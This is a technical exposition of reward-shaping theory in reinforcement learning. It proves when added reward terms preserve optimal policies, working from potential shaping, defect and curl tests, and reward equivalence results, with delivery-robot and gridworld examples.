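The three-state environment requires s₀, s₁ and s₂ to be different, but the pair with the defect may include the reference state or consist of the same state twice.

If s₂ is the reference state s₀, the two routes are identical, because each goes to s₀ and stays there. The formula then gives Δ = 0, so no defect can occur at such a pair.

If s₁ and s₂ are the same state, the defect concerns staying in place. In s₁, the agent can stay or leave for s₀, and leaving earns a true reward of Δ/2. An agent that stays faces the same choice at the next step, so the gain from staying repeats. Compared with leaving at once, staying forever adds Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + … = Δ/(1−γ) from F, which exceeds the true reward of Δ/2 for leaving.

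If s₁ is the reference state, the agent chooses in s₀ between staying there and going to s₂, from which it must return. Alternating forever between the two states adds Δ/(1−γ²) more from F than staying forever, since the choice comes up every second step. The true reward for staying now comes at every step and adds up to (Δ/2)/(1−γ). Subtracting this from the extra reward from F leaves Δ/(2(1+γ)), which still has the same sign as Δ.

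The next table gives the figures for γ = 0.9 and Δ = 1.

| States | Agent's alternatives | Extra return from F for the second | True return for the first | Lead of the second under R + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | Direct, or through s₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s₁ = s₂ | Leave s₁, or stay forever | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| s₁ = s₀ | Stay in s₀, or alternate with s₂ | 5.26 | 5 | 0.26 |

The margin in the last row is small. A true reward of 0.6 for each step in s₀ would add up to 6, and F would no longer overturn the optimal choice. With Δ/2, the construction works for every γ below 1. If Δ is negative, all the signs reverse and the argument is the same.

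This completes the proof for discounted problems, including those with infinitely many states. If the size of F never exceeds C, the size of the potential constructed from it never exceeds C/(1−γ). The only added rewards that preserve optimal policies in every environment are therefore shaping terms of bounded potentials, which are exactly the terms covered by the sufficiency half of the proof.

### Using the defect as a test

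A designer can also use the formula for Δ to test a proposed term without knowing anything about the dynamics. The designer picks any reference state, calculates Δ for every pair of states, and checks whether every result is zero.

In the delivery robot example, with γ = ½ and the Office as the reference state, the bonus of 5 gives Δ = 5 for the pair Depot and Store. This bonus changes the optimal policy in an environment where reaching the Office directly from the Depot earns a reward of 2.5 and parcels earn nothing. The robot should go straight to the Office, but with the bonus it drives to the Store first, because that earns 5 instead of 2.5.

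An added reward of 4 for staying in the Store gives Δ = 4 for the pair (Store, Store). If the true reward for going to the Office is 2 and the robot can choose to stay, it stays forever and collects 8.

The shaping term with Φ(Store) = 10 passes the test. It adds 5 for going from the Depot to the Store and −10 for going from the Store to the Office, so Δ = 5 + ½ × (−10) = 0. Δ is also 0 for the other pairs, and the formula for Φ recovers the original potential of 10 at the Store and 0 elsewhere.

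A common shortcut fails the test. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, the Brown University slides with the football example, remarks that people who use potential shaping sometimes leave out the discount, so that they add Φ(s') − Φ(s). If the problem itself has γ below 1, this term has the defect

Δ = (1−γ)[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)],

which is nonzero whenever the potential varies between states. The reason is that Φ(s') − Φ(s) equals the correct shaping term plus (1−γ)Φ(s'), so the designer is also paying the agent at each step in proportion to the potential of the state it enters.

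With γ = 0.99, omitting the discount from the shaping formula changes the reward only slightly at each step, but these differences can accumulate enough to change the optimal policy. Suppose an agent is in a state with a potential of 20 and can either stay forever or leave permanently for a state with a potential of 0. Without the discount in the formula, staying adds 0 and leaving adds −20. If leaving has a true reward of 10 and staying has none, the agent stays, because leaving totals −10. With the correct formula, staying adds −0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of −20. Leaving also adds −20, so the agent leaves to get the true reward of 10.

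### What the proof relies on

The proof can use any dynamics, so it uses an environment in which the agent can choose to go from s₁ to either s₂ or s₀. If a designer knows that some of those moves are impossible, the example doesn't apply, so partial knowledge of the dynamics may allow added rewards other than potential shaping. This is why Ng and colleagues qualify their necessity claim with "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

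But the invented dynamics are simple: every action has a deterministic outcome, and at most three states matter. So for discounted problems, knowing that the environment has no randomness does not make any additional term safe. In the icy road example, randomness exposed a bad term by changing the robot's options, but changing where the actions lead has the same effect.

The proof also relies on choosing R to match the defect. In the numerical example, if the direct route had a true reward of 2, it would still be the best choice after the addition, at 2 against 1. A term that fails the test can therefore be harmless for a particular reward. For example, adding R to itself doubles every reward and leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

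The choice of Δ/2 gives the theorem its strong form. Jenner and colleagues use a quicker argument, in which the true reward is zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal before the addition, so a safe F would have to leave every policy optimal, and it can't if one route earns more from F than another. This proves that the set of optimal policies changes, but an agent that takes the favoured route loses nothing, since both routes have the same true reward. At the other extreme, a true reward equal to Δ produces a tie after the addition, and the agent may still choose correctly. With any amount strictly between these two, no policy is optimal both before and after the addition, at least when the three states are different. As the amount approaches |Δ| from below, so does the agent's loss.

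Finally, the agent must have at least two actions. With only one action, there is only one policy, so it is optimal whatever the added reward.

The theorem applies to defects of any size, but their size limits how much return can be lost. If F ignores the action, its value for each pair of states is a potential-based term plus a defect, and the potential-based term doesn't affect how policies compare. If every defect lies between 0 and d, the defects add between 0 and d/(1−γ) to any return. A policy that is optimal under R + F can therefore fall short of the best return under R by at most d/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and defects between 0 and 0.01, the loss is at most 0.1. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much true returns differ in the task.

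### The version without discounting

When γ is 1, the formula for Φ(s₀) divides by zero. In that case, Ng and colleagues assume an absorbing state and use it as s₀. In Wang and colleagues' restatement, F has to be a difference of potentials only for transitions that start outside s₀, and the transition function in the counterexample must also lead to s₀ under every policy.

The potential becomes Φ(s₀) = 0 and Φ(s) = −F(s,s₀) for the other states. Setting Φ(s₀) to zero loses no generality, because without discounting one can add a constant to the whole potential and every difference stays the same. The defect is

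Δ = F(s₁,s₂) + F(s₂,s₀) − F(s₁,s₀).

If s₁ and s₂ are different, the three-state environment works as before, since every policy in it reaches s₀ within two steps.

Parr's intuition for the undiscounted case is that the added rewards must sum to zero around every cycle. The bicycle bonus breaks this rule because a step forward adds 3 and a step back adds 0. When the task ends at a goal, though, the rule can miss a harmful bonus. Suppose a footballing robot gets an extra 1 for scoring from the left. No cycle contains this bonus, because the game ends there, but it can still make the robot move left when it had a slightly better shot from where it stood. The defect detects this problem because it compares two routes to the end. The rule also fails in discounted problems. With a potential of 10 at the Store and γ = ½, a round trip from the Store to the Depot and back adds −10 + ½ × 5 = −7.5,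 even though the shaping term leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With discounting, the comparison should be between routes with the same start, end and length.

The case where s₁ and s₂ are the same state needs a new environment. The defect then reduces to F(s₁,s₁), so any added reward for staying in place is a defect. The earlier example let the agent stay forever, which the undiscounted theorem forbids. No deterministic environment can replace it, because if every policy must reach s₀, no action can keep the agent in a state outside s₀, and the agent never collects the reward for staying.

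Random transitions solve the problem. Suppose one action in s₁ leads straight to s₀, while the other leads to s₀ half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. An agent that keeps choosing the uncertain action stays in place once on average (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), so it receives an extra Δ from F. Suppose also that R gives Δ/2 for the certain action and 0 for the uncertain one. If Δ is positive, the certain action is best before F is added, and the uncertain action is better by Δ/2 afterwards. If Δ is negative, the uncertain action is best before and the certain action is best afterwards. The same construction shows that a term can change the optimal policy even if it favours one action over another only when the agent stays where it is.

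## Is potential shaping with positive scaling really the whole list?

The necessity proof fixes a term F and then picks a reward whose optimal policies change when F is added. Suppose instead that we are given two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, with the same optimal policies under every transition function. Must one be a scaled and shaped version of the other?

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies under all dynamics without differing by potential shaping and positive scaling, as small examples show. In the abstract of their 1999 paper, Ng and colleagues write that "any other transformation" may lead to suboptimal policies, which sounds as if their theorem covers every way of getting from one reward to another. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call the necessity half of the theorem a partial converse and limit it to additive transformations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse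 Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares pairs of rewards, but states only that differing by shaping and positive scaling is sufficient for them to have the same optimal policies under all dynamics.

### Two payments for one action

Suppose that when the delivery robot chooses "deliver" in the Store, R₁ gives it 1 if it slips and stays there, and 0.5 if it reaches the Office. R₂ swaps these two amounts, and both reward functions give 0 for every other transition. Apart from the place names, this example comes from Skalse and Abate.

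Let p be the probability of slipping and q the probability of reaching the Office. An attempt then earns p + ½q on average under R₁ and ½p + q under R₂. Since nothing else earns anything, a policy's expected return is this average multiplied by N(π), the expected discounted number of attempts:

V₁ = (p + ½q) N(π)

V₂ = (½p + q) N(π).

N(π) depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. Both averages are positive unless p and q are both zero, in which case every policy earns 0 under both rewards. So R₁ and R₂ both rank policies by N(π) under every transition function, which gives them the same policy ordering and therefore the same optimal policies.

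The table shows what happens as the road gets icier, if the robot always either slips or arrives.

| Chance of slipping | Average per attempt, R₁ | Average per attempt, R₂ | Factor from R₁ to R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In each environment, the returns under R₂ are a positive multiple of the returns under R₁, but the factor changes with the dynamics. Positive scaling allows only one factor for every environment.

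Shaping can't account for the difference between the two rewards. Both give 0 for "shuttle" on every transition, so the shaping term would have to be 0 on all of those transitions, including any where the robot stays in place. For those, γΦ(s) − Φ(s) = 0, so Φ is 0 in every state. That leaves only scaling, and no single λ turns 1 into 0.5 and 0.5 into 1.

This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, because the difference F = R₂ − R₁ preserves optimal policies when added to R₁ but can change them when added to other rewards.

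The two rewards agree only because the robot has just one thing worth doing. If both also gave 0.75 for "shuttle" in the Store, then at a site where both actions lead from the Store to the Office, shuttling would be optimal under R₁ (0.75 against 0.5) and delivering under R₂ (1 against 0.75).

### An action that is always better

A simple calculation gives a much larger set of exceptions. Let γ be 0.9 and the agent have two actions, a₁ and a₂. The reward for a₁ is always between 1 and 1.1, and the reward for a₂ is never more than 0. Within these limits, the rewards may depend on the state and the next state in any way.

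An agent that always chooses a₁ collects at least 1 per step, which adds up to at least 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. No agent can collect more than 1.1 per step, or 11 in total. If the agent chooses a₂ now, it gets at most 0 for this step and at most 11 from the next step on, which is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9 today. Under any dynamics, therefore,

Q\*(s,a₁) ≥ 10 and Q\*(s,a₂) ≤ 9.9

in every state. The only optimal policy is to choose a₁ everywhere, and this holds for every reward in the range.

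Many of these rewards are not related by shaping and scaling. Let R₁ give 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂ in every state, and let R₂ be the same except that a₂ gives −5 in one state. Shaping adds the same amount to both actions on a given transition, so it doesn't change the gap between their rewards, and scaling multiplies every gap by the same λ. From R₁ to R₂, the gap goes from 1 to 6 in one state and stays at 1 in the others.

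With three states and two actions, a reward function consists of 18 numbers, and in this example each can vary independently within its limits. Shaping and scaling offer only four free choices, λ and the three potentials, so they miss most of this variation.

The upper limit of 1.1 is close to the highest that works. The calculation works only if the largest reward for a₁ is less than 1/γ times the smallest, which is about 1.11 here. With a limit of 1.2, a₁ could keep the agent in a state where it earns 1 per step, while a₂ earns 0 and moves the agent to a state where a₁ earns 1.2 per step forever. Moving is then worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, which is more than the 10 from staying. With γ = 0.99, the rewards for a₁ can vary by only about 1%.

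These rewards have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. Suppose there are two states, and a coin toss decides the next state whatever the agent does. Under R₁, choosing a₂ only in the first state is as bad as choosing it only in the second. Under R₂, one of these mistakes is worse than the other. The robot's two rewards, by contrast, rank all policies the same way.

These exceptions probably matter little to a designer, because a task in which one action is best everywhere requires no planning. But they matter when summarizing the theorem, because they fill a region of the space of rewards rather than being isolated cases.

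### Rewards that depend only on the state

The stronger claim is true for one common class of rewards, those that depend only on the state the agent arrives in. Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two such rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when R₂ = αR₁ + c, with α positive and c constant.

Their proof first rescales both rewards so that the worst state gives 0 and the best gives 1. If the rescaled rewards still differ, their optimal policies differ in some environment. Suppose both rewards have the same best and worst states, but a third state s gives 0.4 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second. Let one action always lead to s, and the other lead to the best state half the time and to the worst state otherwise. The gamble is worth 0.5 per step, so it is optimal under the first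 reward and suboptimal under the second. If the rewards have different best or worst states, a choice between two certain destinations is enough to make the optimal policies differ.

This works because a state gives the same reward however the agent reaches it, so an environment can be designed to let the agent choose between any state and any gamble over other states. The robot, however, can never choose between slipping and arriving, because they are two possible outcomes of the same action in the same state, and the dynamics determine their probabilities.

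Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got a shorter list by using a stricter definition of equivalence. They model a person whose background preferences, such as a driver's courtesy towards pedestrians, stay the same across tasks, while each task adds its own reward, such as one for parallel parking. They call two background rewards equivalent only if the optimal policies match after *any* task reward is added, in any environment. Such rewards can differ only by a constant. Doubling the background reward can now change the optimal policies, because courtesy then counts twice as much relative to parking.

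Amin and colleagues impose the 1999 requirement in another setting. The difference between the two background rewards is a fixed term that must preserve optimal policies whatever reward it is added to, so positive scaling is no longer an allowed change.

### Rewards that depend on the state and the action

Many papers let the reward depend on the state and the action but not on the next state. As Skalse and Abate note, a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) fits this format only if the potential Φ is constant, and shaping then just adds the same number to every reward.

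When the environment is known and fixed, more reward changes preserve the optimal policies. For example, a designer can replace Φ(s') with its average over next states, as in the family of equivalent rewards that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes. But this average depends on the transition function, so a term that preserves the optimal policies in one environment may change them in another.

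Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for choosing unpredictably and therefore take every action with some probability. With three states and two actions, the reward consists of six numbers, and the agent's policy in one environment determines them up to one free number per state. If the agent also acts on the same reward under a second, sufficiently different transition function, only a shared constant remains unknown. Positive scaling is ruled out too, because larger rewards make such an agent's choices less random.

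For ordinary agents, a short argument shows that if two state-action rewards produce the same policy ordering under every transition function, they differ only by a positive factor and a constant.

First consider an environment in which the next state is a random draw from all states, whatever the agent does. Each state then has a fixed weight in the return, and the agent's choices affect only its immediate rewards. The two rewards rank all policies alike, including randomised ones, only if the gaps between actions under R₂ are λ times the gaps under R₁, with the same λ in every state. Therefore

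R₂(s,a) = λR₁(s,a) + c(s)

for some function c of the state.

Now suppose that c differs between two states x and y, and that R₁ distinguishes between two actions in some state z. If z is y, we swap the names of x and y. In a second environment, an agent in y can stay there or move to x, where it remains forever. If z is a third state, the agent starts in z, and every action there leads to y. If z is x, the agent starts in y.

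Take a policy that randomises in every state, and adjust it so that the agent leaves y slightly sooner. This may change its return under R₁, but the agent can compensate by taking the better action in z slightly more or less often. The old and new policies then tie under R₁. They don't tie under R₂, because the agent now collects c(x) for more of the time and c(y) for less. So c must be constant after all. (If R₁ doesn't distinguish between actions anywhere, then neither does R₂, and the theorem of Amin and Singh applies.)

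This argument assumes that the two rewards rank all policies the same way. If they only have to share their optimal policies, there are further exceptions, because we can choose rewards for a₁ and a₂ that depend only on the state and the action.

The table lists the changes each requirement allows when γ is below 1 and there are at least two actions. "Everywhere" means under every transition function.

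| The reward may depend on | One added term, safe for every reward | Two rewards with the same ordering everywhere | Two rewards with the same optimal policies everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Constant | Constant and scaling | Constant and scaling |
| State and action | Constant | Constant and scaling | More than these |
| State, action and next state | Potential shaping | More than shaping and scaling | More than shaping and scaling |

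### The condition that does single out shaping and scaling

Skalse and Abate considered pairs of rewards that rank all probability distributions over trajectories from a given state in the same way, including distributions that no environment could produce. They found that when rewards may depend on the next state, two rewards meet this requirement exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and positive scaling.

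It is easy to show that potential shaping and positive scaling preserve the order of lotteries over trajectories from a state s. Shaping lowers the return of every trajectory from s by Φ(s), and scaling multiplies every return by λ > 0, so the expected returns of all the lotteries change by the same rule and keep their order.

For the other direction, assume finitely many states and actions. Two trajectories that agree for a long time have nearly equal returns, because discounting makes the later differences small. From this it follows that some trajectory H from s has the highest return under R₁ and some trajectory L has the lowest. Any other trajectory ξ lies somewhere between them:

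G₁(ξ) = pG₁(H) + (1 − p)G₁(L)

for some p between 0 and 1. Under R₁, then, ξ is exactly as good as a lottery that gives H with probability p and L otherwise. Since the two rewards rank lotteries alike, the same tie holds under R₂:

G₂(ξ) = pG₂(H) + (1 − p)G₂(L).

The same p places ξ between H and L under both rewards, so the two returns lie on a straight line, G₂ = λG₁ + b, with

λ = [G₂(H) − G₂(L)] / [G₁(H) − G₁(L)].

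This λ is positive because H is better than L under both rewards. If all trajectories tie, λ = 1 works. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used the same kind of argument in the 1940s to show that a person's preferences between gambles fix a utility function up to scale and a constant.

The gambles are essential because two sets of returns can rank trajectories the same way but rank gambles over them differently. For example, returns of 0, 1 and 2 put three trajectories in the same order as returns of 0, 1 and 5. But an even gamble between the best and the worst is worth 1 with the first set, the same as the middle trajectory, and 2.5 with the second, more than the middle trajectory's 1.

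It remains to get from returns back to rewards. The constant b may depend on the starting state, so write it as b(s). The factor λ can't, because a trajectory from s becomes a trajectory from s' after one step, and the first step only shifts and discounts what follows. Let D = R₂ − λR₁. Every trajectory from s then has a return of exactly b(s) under D. Splitting off the first step gives

b(s) = D(s,a,s') + γb(s').

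Setting Φ = −b gives D(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s), so R₂ is R₁ scaled by λ and then shaped. Jenner and colleagues call a reward like D conservative because its return is the same along every infinite trajectory from a given state. They prove that every conservative reward is the shaping term of a bounded potential.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues had earlier proved a version for a single environment, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). Their lotteries can mix trajectories that start in different states, so the potential must be equal at all of those states. Rewards for transitions the agent can never reach may change freely.

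### Why policies cannot produce every lottery

The robot's two rewards fail the lottery condition because they rank two trajectories from the Store in opposite orders. In the first, the robot tries to deliver, slips, and never tries again. In the second, it tries to deliver and arrives. The first trajectory has a return of 1 under R₁ and 0.5 under R₂, while the second has a return of 0.5 under R₁ and 1 under R₂. But both begin with the same action in the same state, so no policy can select one over the other.

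A transition function also has to give the same odds every time the robot takes the same action in the same state. If the robot slips with probability p on each attempt, the trajectory in which it slips once and arrives on its second attempt has probability at most p(1 − p), which is never more than ¼. No transition function can make that trajectory certain, although a lottery can.

Skalse and Abate point out that agreement on all lotteries would carry over even to environments with memory, where the odds depend on what happened earlier. Agreement under every ordinary transition function doesn't guarantee agreement in those environments. Suppose the road out of the Store is icy now but will thaw by the next step, and the robot can make only one attempt. With γ = 0.9, trying now earns 1 under R₁ and waiting earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so trying now is better. Under R₂, trying now earns 0.5 and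 waiting earns 0.9, so waiting is better.

Making the weather part of the state would restore the Markov property. "Deliver" would then earn rewards in two states, Store with ice and Store without, and the robot would have more than one thing worth doing. The equivalence of R₁ and R₂ therefore depends on the list of states leaving out nothing relevant. Shaping and scaling don't have this weakness, since they preserve the order of all lotteries.

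### Transformations that treat each reward differently

Skalse and colleagues define a reward transformation as any map from reward functions to reward functions. Some maps, such as adding a fixed F or doubling, apply the same rule to every reward function, but the definition doesn't require this. For example, one map swaps the robot's R₁ and R₂ and leaves every other reward function unchanged. It preserves the policy ordering for every reward function and every transition function, but no choice of λ and Φ turns R₁ into R₂. So the claim that only shaping and scaling are safe is false for transformations in general, as well as for pairs.

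Some non-additive rules are easy to check. Suppose a designer replaces every reward r with g(r), using the same g for every reward function. This can change the optimal policy even if g preserves the order of the individual rewards. For example, taking square roots turns the original robot's rewards of 4 and 10 into 2 and 3.16. On dry ground with γ = ½, the fetching policy was better before the change, but it is now worth 1.58, less than the 2 for delivering directly.

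If replacing each reward r with g(r) is to preserve optimal policies for every reward function and every transition function, g must be a straight line with a positive slope, so it can only scale rewards by a positive number and add a constant. In a state where one action gives y for certain and the other gives x or z with an average of y, the two actions tie if the future is the same in all cases. They must still tie after the change, so g of the average must equal the average of g. This holds for every x, z and set of odds only if g is a straight line.

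Less is known about which changes preserve comparisons between single trajectories, rather than lotteries over them. Skalse and colleagues show that in a given environment, the order of trajectories is preserved by positive scaling, changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions, and shaping whose potential is the same at all starting states. In some environments, it is also preserved by other changes that maintain the order of the rewards and keep zero rewards at zero. They do not know whether there is an environment where none of these extra changes preserve the order of trajectories, and they suggest that a full description may require new classes of transformation.

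There is also no complete description of the pairs of reward functions that order policies the same way under every transition function. Skalse and Abate give the robot's pair as a counterexample and say that characterising the rest would take a more careful analysis of how changes in the dynamics affect the ordering. They did not pursue it because the reward-learning methods they study cannot guarantee agreement across environments anyway.

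## How much must be unknown about the dynamics before only potential shaping is safe?

The 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues uses an environment in which the agent can go from s₁ to s₀ either directly or through s₂. In a gridworld, where an agent moves between neighbouring cells, those three states may be far apart, so the designer knows the agent can't jump between them. The designer may be unsure only about where the walls are, or whether the agent sometimes slips. The theorem doesn't settle whether terms other than potential shaping are safe for such a designer. Jenner and colleagues showed that, under a fairly mild condition, being able to rule out certain transitions makes no further terms safe.

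### A list of possible transitions

A transition graph consists of the states, the actions, the discount factor and a list of the transitions (s,a,s') that might be possible. An MDP is compatible with the graph if it gives probability zero to every transition missing from the list. A compatible MDP may also give probability zero to transitions on the list, so the graph shows only which transitions the designer can rule out. Rewards are bounded, γ is below 1, and every state has at least one outgoing transition, possibly back to itself.

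Jenner and colleagues' example is a grid of four cells. The designer knows that the agent can't move between the two cells on the left, can't move upwards on the right, and can't move diagonally.

| From | Possible next cells |
|---|---|
| Top left | Top left, top right |
| Top right | Top right, top left, bottom right |
| Bottom right | Bottom right, bottom left |
| Bottom left | Bottom left, bottom right |

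An MDP with additional walls is compatible with this graph, and so is one in which the agent can never stay in place. A fully open grid is not compatible, because it allows moves that the graph rules out.

The 1999 theorem corresponds to a complete graph, in which any action might lead from any state to any other. The four-cell graph includes 9 of the 16 ordered pairs of cells. A grid of 100 × 100 cells has 100 million ordered pairs, and only 49,600 of them join a cell to itself or to a neighbour.

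### What the theorem requires

A reward is conservative on a transition graph if all infinite trajectories that start from the same state and use only the graph's transitions have equal returns. A reward of 1 for moving down on the right of the grid and 0 for everything else is not conservative, because from the top right, an agent that moves down collects 1 and an agent that stays collects 0.

A conservative reward is still the shaping term of a bounded potential. The 1999 construction defines Φ(s) using a trajectory that jumps from s to a common reference state, but any infinite trajectory from s works. A grid needs this more general choice because most cells are several steps away from any reference cell.

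A graph has distinguishing actions if, whenever the agent might go from a state to either of two different states, one action might lead to the first and a different action might lead to the second. The agent can then choose between the two states in at least one MDP compatible with the graph. The four-cell grid meets this condition if the agent has one action for each direction and one for staying.

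Theorem 3 of the paper then has two parts:

- If F is the shaping term of a bounded potential on the listed transitions, adding F preserves the optimal policies for every reward and every compatible MDP.
- If the graph has distinguishing actions, no other F does.

Ruling out transitions only lets the designer give F any value on them. In the 100 × 100 grid, a designer who has ruled out more than 99.9% of all pairs of cells still has to use potential shaping on the rest.

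The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the 1999 converse assumed complete dynamics and credit the 2022 paper with the weaker assumption. In 2026, Bahrpeyma still gives the older form of the necessity result, which applies to shaping terms that must be safe without further assumptions about transitions or rewards.

### The proof

If F is safe, then by the earlier argument with a true reward of zero, F gives every policy the same expected return from any given state, in every compatible MDP. F therefore also preserves the full policy ordering, so requiring only that the optimal policies stay the same doesn't allow any more choices of F.

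As in the 1999 proof, F can't favour one of two actions that might lead to the same next state, because in some compatible MDP both are certain to lead there.

Now take two infinite trajectories from the same state. Jenner and colleagues choose dynamics in which every step on either trajectory happens with certainty when the agent takes the corresponding action. If both trajectories use the same action in the same state but continue to different states, a distinguishing action replaces one of the two. This leaves the return unchanged, because F ignores the action. Since every policy is optimal under F, following the first trajectory for one step loses nothing:

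V\*(s₀) = F(s₀,s₁) + γV\*(s₁).

The same holds at s₁, s₂ and so on. After t steps the remainder is γ^t V\*(s_t), which shrinks to zero, so V\*(s₀) equals the return of the first trajectory. By the same argument it equals the return of the second, so F is conservative.

This proof has a gap as written. A trajectory can return to a state several times and move to a different next state each time, so the dynamics need a separate action for each of those next states. Distinguishing actions guarantee separate actions only for two next states at a time. With two actions and three possible next states, the required dynamics may not exist, even in a complete graph.

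Changing one state at a time closes the gap. Choose one possible next state for every state, which fixes a path from each of them. Then change the choice in a single state x, from y to z. Two different actions can lead to y and z, so one compatible MDP contains both the old paths and the new ones. All policies tie in that MDP, so the return from each state stays the same. We can repeat this for any finite number of states, and discounting makes the choices far along a path negligible. Every set of choices therefore gives a state s the same return, W(s). For any possible step from x to z, some set of choices includes it, so

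W(x) = F(x,z) + γW(z).

With Φ = −W, this says that F(x,z) = γΦ(z) − Φ(x).

### Deterministic environments

If every action in every state has exactly one possible result, only one MDP is compatible with the graph, so the designer knows the dynamics completely. The graph also has distinguishing actions, because two different results must come from two different actions. By the theorem, potential shaping is therefore the only safe term on the transitions that can happen, even though the dynamics are fully known.

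In a deterministic environment, only potential shaping is safe even when the dynamics are fully known, because F must be safe for every reward R. If a designer knows the floor plan of a warehouse and the robot never slips, they still can't safely add any other bonus unless they also know something about R. Uncertainty about the dynamics matters only where one action can have several outcomes.

### A local test

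Checking that F is conservative requires comparing infinite trajectories, but computing the curl requires comparing only two-step paths. Jenner and colleagues call two such paths with the same start and end a diamond. The defect from the 1999 construction is the curl on one particular kind of diamond, which a grid might not contain.

Take the bonus of 1 for moving down on the right, with γ = 0.9. The agent can get from the top right to the bottom right in two steps by moving down and then waiting, or by waiting and then moving down:

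- Down, then wait: 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1
- Wait, then down: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The curl is 0.1, so the bonus is not conservative. The agent can collect the bonus only once, because it can never climb back, but the bonus can still do harm. Suppose the true reward is 0.05 for each step that ends in the top row. Staying there forever is worth 0.5, but an agent offered the bonus moves down immediately to collect 1 and earns no true reward.

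The designer can repair this bonus as in the three-state example, by giving both bottom cells a potential of 1.11.

A conservative reward has zero curl on every diamond. The converse holds if the graph is diamond-complete, which means that any two transitions from the same state can continue to a common state in one more step. The proof fills the space between two infinite trajectories with diamonds, one in the first layer, two in the second, and so on. When we add up their discounted curls, the interior steps cancel. After N layers, this leaves the difference between the two returns over N steps, plus a boundary term. The boundary term covers 2N steps, each discounted by γ^N, so it vanishes as N grows.

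Any graph in which the agent can reverse every move in one step is diamond-complete, because the agent can return to the shared starting state after either transition. This covers gridworlds with any arrangement of ordinary walls. In such a world, a designer can test a term by looking only at cells close to each other.

A small nonzero curl gives a weaker guarantee than zero curl. If no curl exceeds ε, the layers add up to a difference in return of at most ε/(1−γ)². With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1 for γ = 0.9 and 10 for γ = 0.99.

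The test works on the four-cell grid even though the grid is not diamond-complete. From the top right, the agent can go left or down, and no cell can be reached from both of the resulting cells in one step. Within each row, the agent can stay in its cell or move to the other, so zero curl forces the potential form in both rows. The diamond formed by waiting and moving down forces it for the move between rows.

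The test stops working if the designer also knows that the agent can never wait. No two different two-step routes in the grid then have the same start and end, so the bonus for moving down passes the test, although it does the same harm as before. The problem shows up in three-step routes. Going down, left and then right earns 1, while going left, right and then down earns 0.81, and both routes end at the bottom right.

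Comparing finite paths, however long, sometimes fails to reveal that a reward change favours one policy over another. In another example from Jenner and colleagues, two endless one-way corridors lead out of one room and never meet. A bonus of 1 for entering the first corridor favours it, but any two finite paths with the same start, end and length are identical here, so comparing them can't reveal the bonus's effect. We can even write the bonus as a difference of potentials, with a potential of 1/γ in the corridor's first cell, 1/γ² in the second and so on. These potentials grow without limit, which is why the theorem requires a bounded potential.

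### When other terms become safe

Any added reward is safe if the agent has only one action in each state. If that action has two possible outcomes, the graph lacks distinguishing actions, and F can add reward for one outcome and not the other without being a shaping term.

A term that isn't potential shaping can be safe even when the agent has real choices in some states. Suppose a robot starts in a state called Dawn, to which it can never return. It has only one action there, and chance then decides whether the weather is wet or dry. Let F be 1 if the weather is wet and 0 on every other transition. Every policy has the same chance of receiving this extra reward, so F is safe for every reward function and any probability of rain. It isn't potential shaping, because Φ(Dawn) would have to be −1 for the wet path and 0 for the dry one. If the robot could choose to return to Dawn, it could seek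 the extra reward again, and F would no longer be safe.

Suppose the robot now has two actions at Dawn, and neither affects the weather. A transition graph can show that both actions might lead to both kinds of weather, but not that the odds are the same for both. The MDPs compatible with the graph therefore include one in which the robot's choice changes the chance of rain, so F fails the theorem's condition. A designer who knows that the odds are the same can still use F safely, so knowledge about probabilities can allow reward terms that would be ruled out if the designer knew only which transitions are possible.

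But distinguishing actions are not always needed. On the icy road, "deliver" takes the delivery robot from the Store either to the Office or nowhere, and no other action can produce either result. The condition fails, yet potential shaping may still be the only safe choice. Let W again be the return that a safe F gives every policy. Because the robot can also shuttle back to the Depot, and can deliver directly from there, W(Store) doesn't depend on the ice. If the robot slips with probability p, delivering must be worth the same:

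p[F(Store,Store) + γW(Store)] + (1−p)[F(Store,Office) + γW(Office)] = W(Store).

The left side is linear in p. If p could be either of two values, say 10% or 20%, the left side must equal W(Store) at both, so it is constant in p. Each bracket then equals W(Store), and F has the potential form. A little uncertainty about p is therefore enough to make potential shaping the only safe choice here, although other shaping terms would also be safe if p were known exactly.

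Distinguishing actions are therefore sufficient but not necessary. Jenner and colleagues leave open whether the result can be generalised to still weaker assumptions.

### Later work

Zhang, Tang and Lan (2026) use the same mathematics for another purpose in *Cochain Perspectives on Temporal-Difference Signals for Learning Beyond Markov Dynamics*. They split an agent's prediction errors into a part that comes from a potential and a remainder, and use the remainder to measure how far a problem departs from the Markov property. Their potential differences have the form u(s') − γu(s), with the discount on the current state, so unlike shaping terms, they don't telescope in a discounted return.

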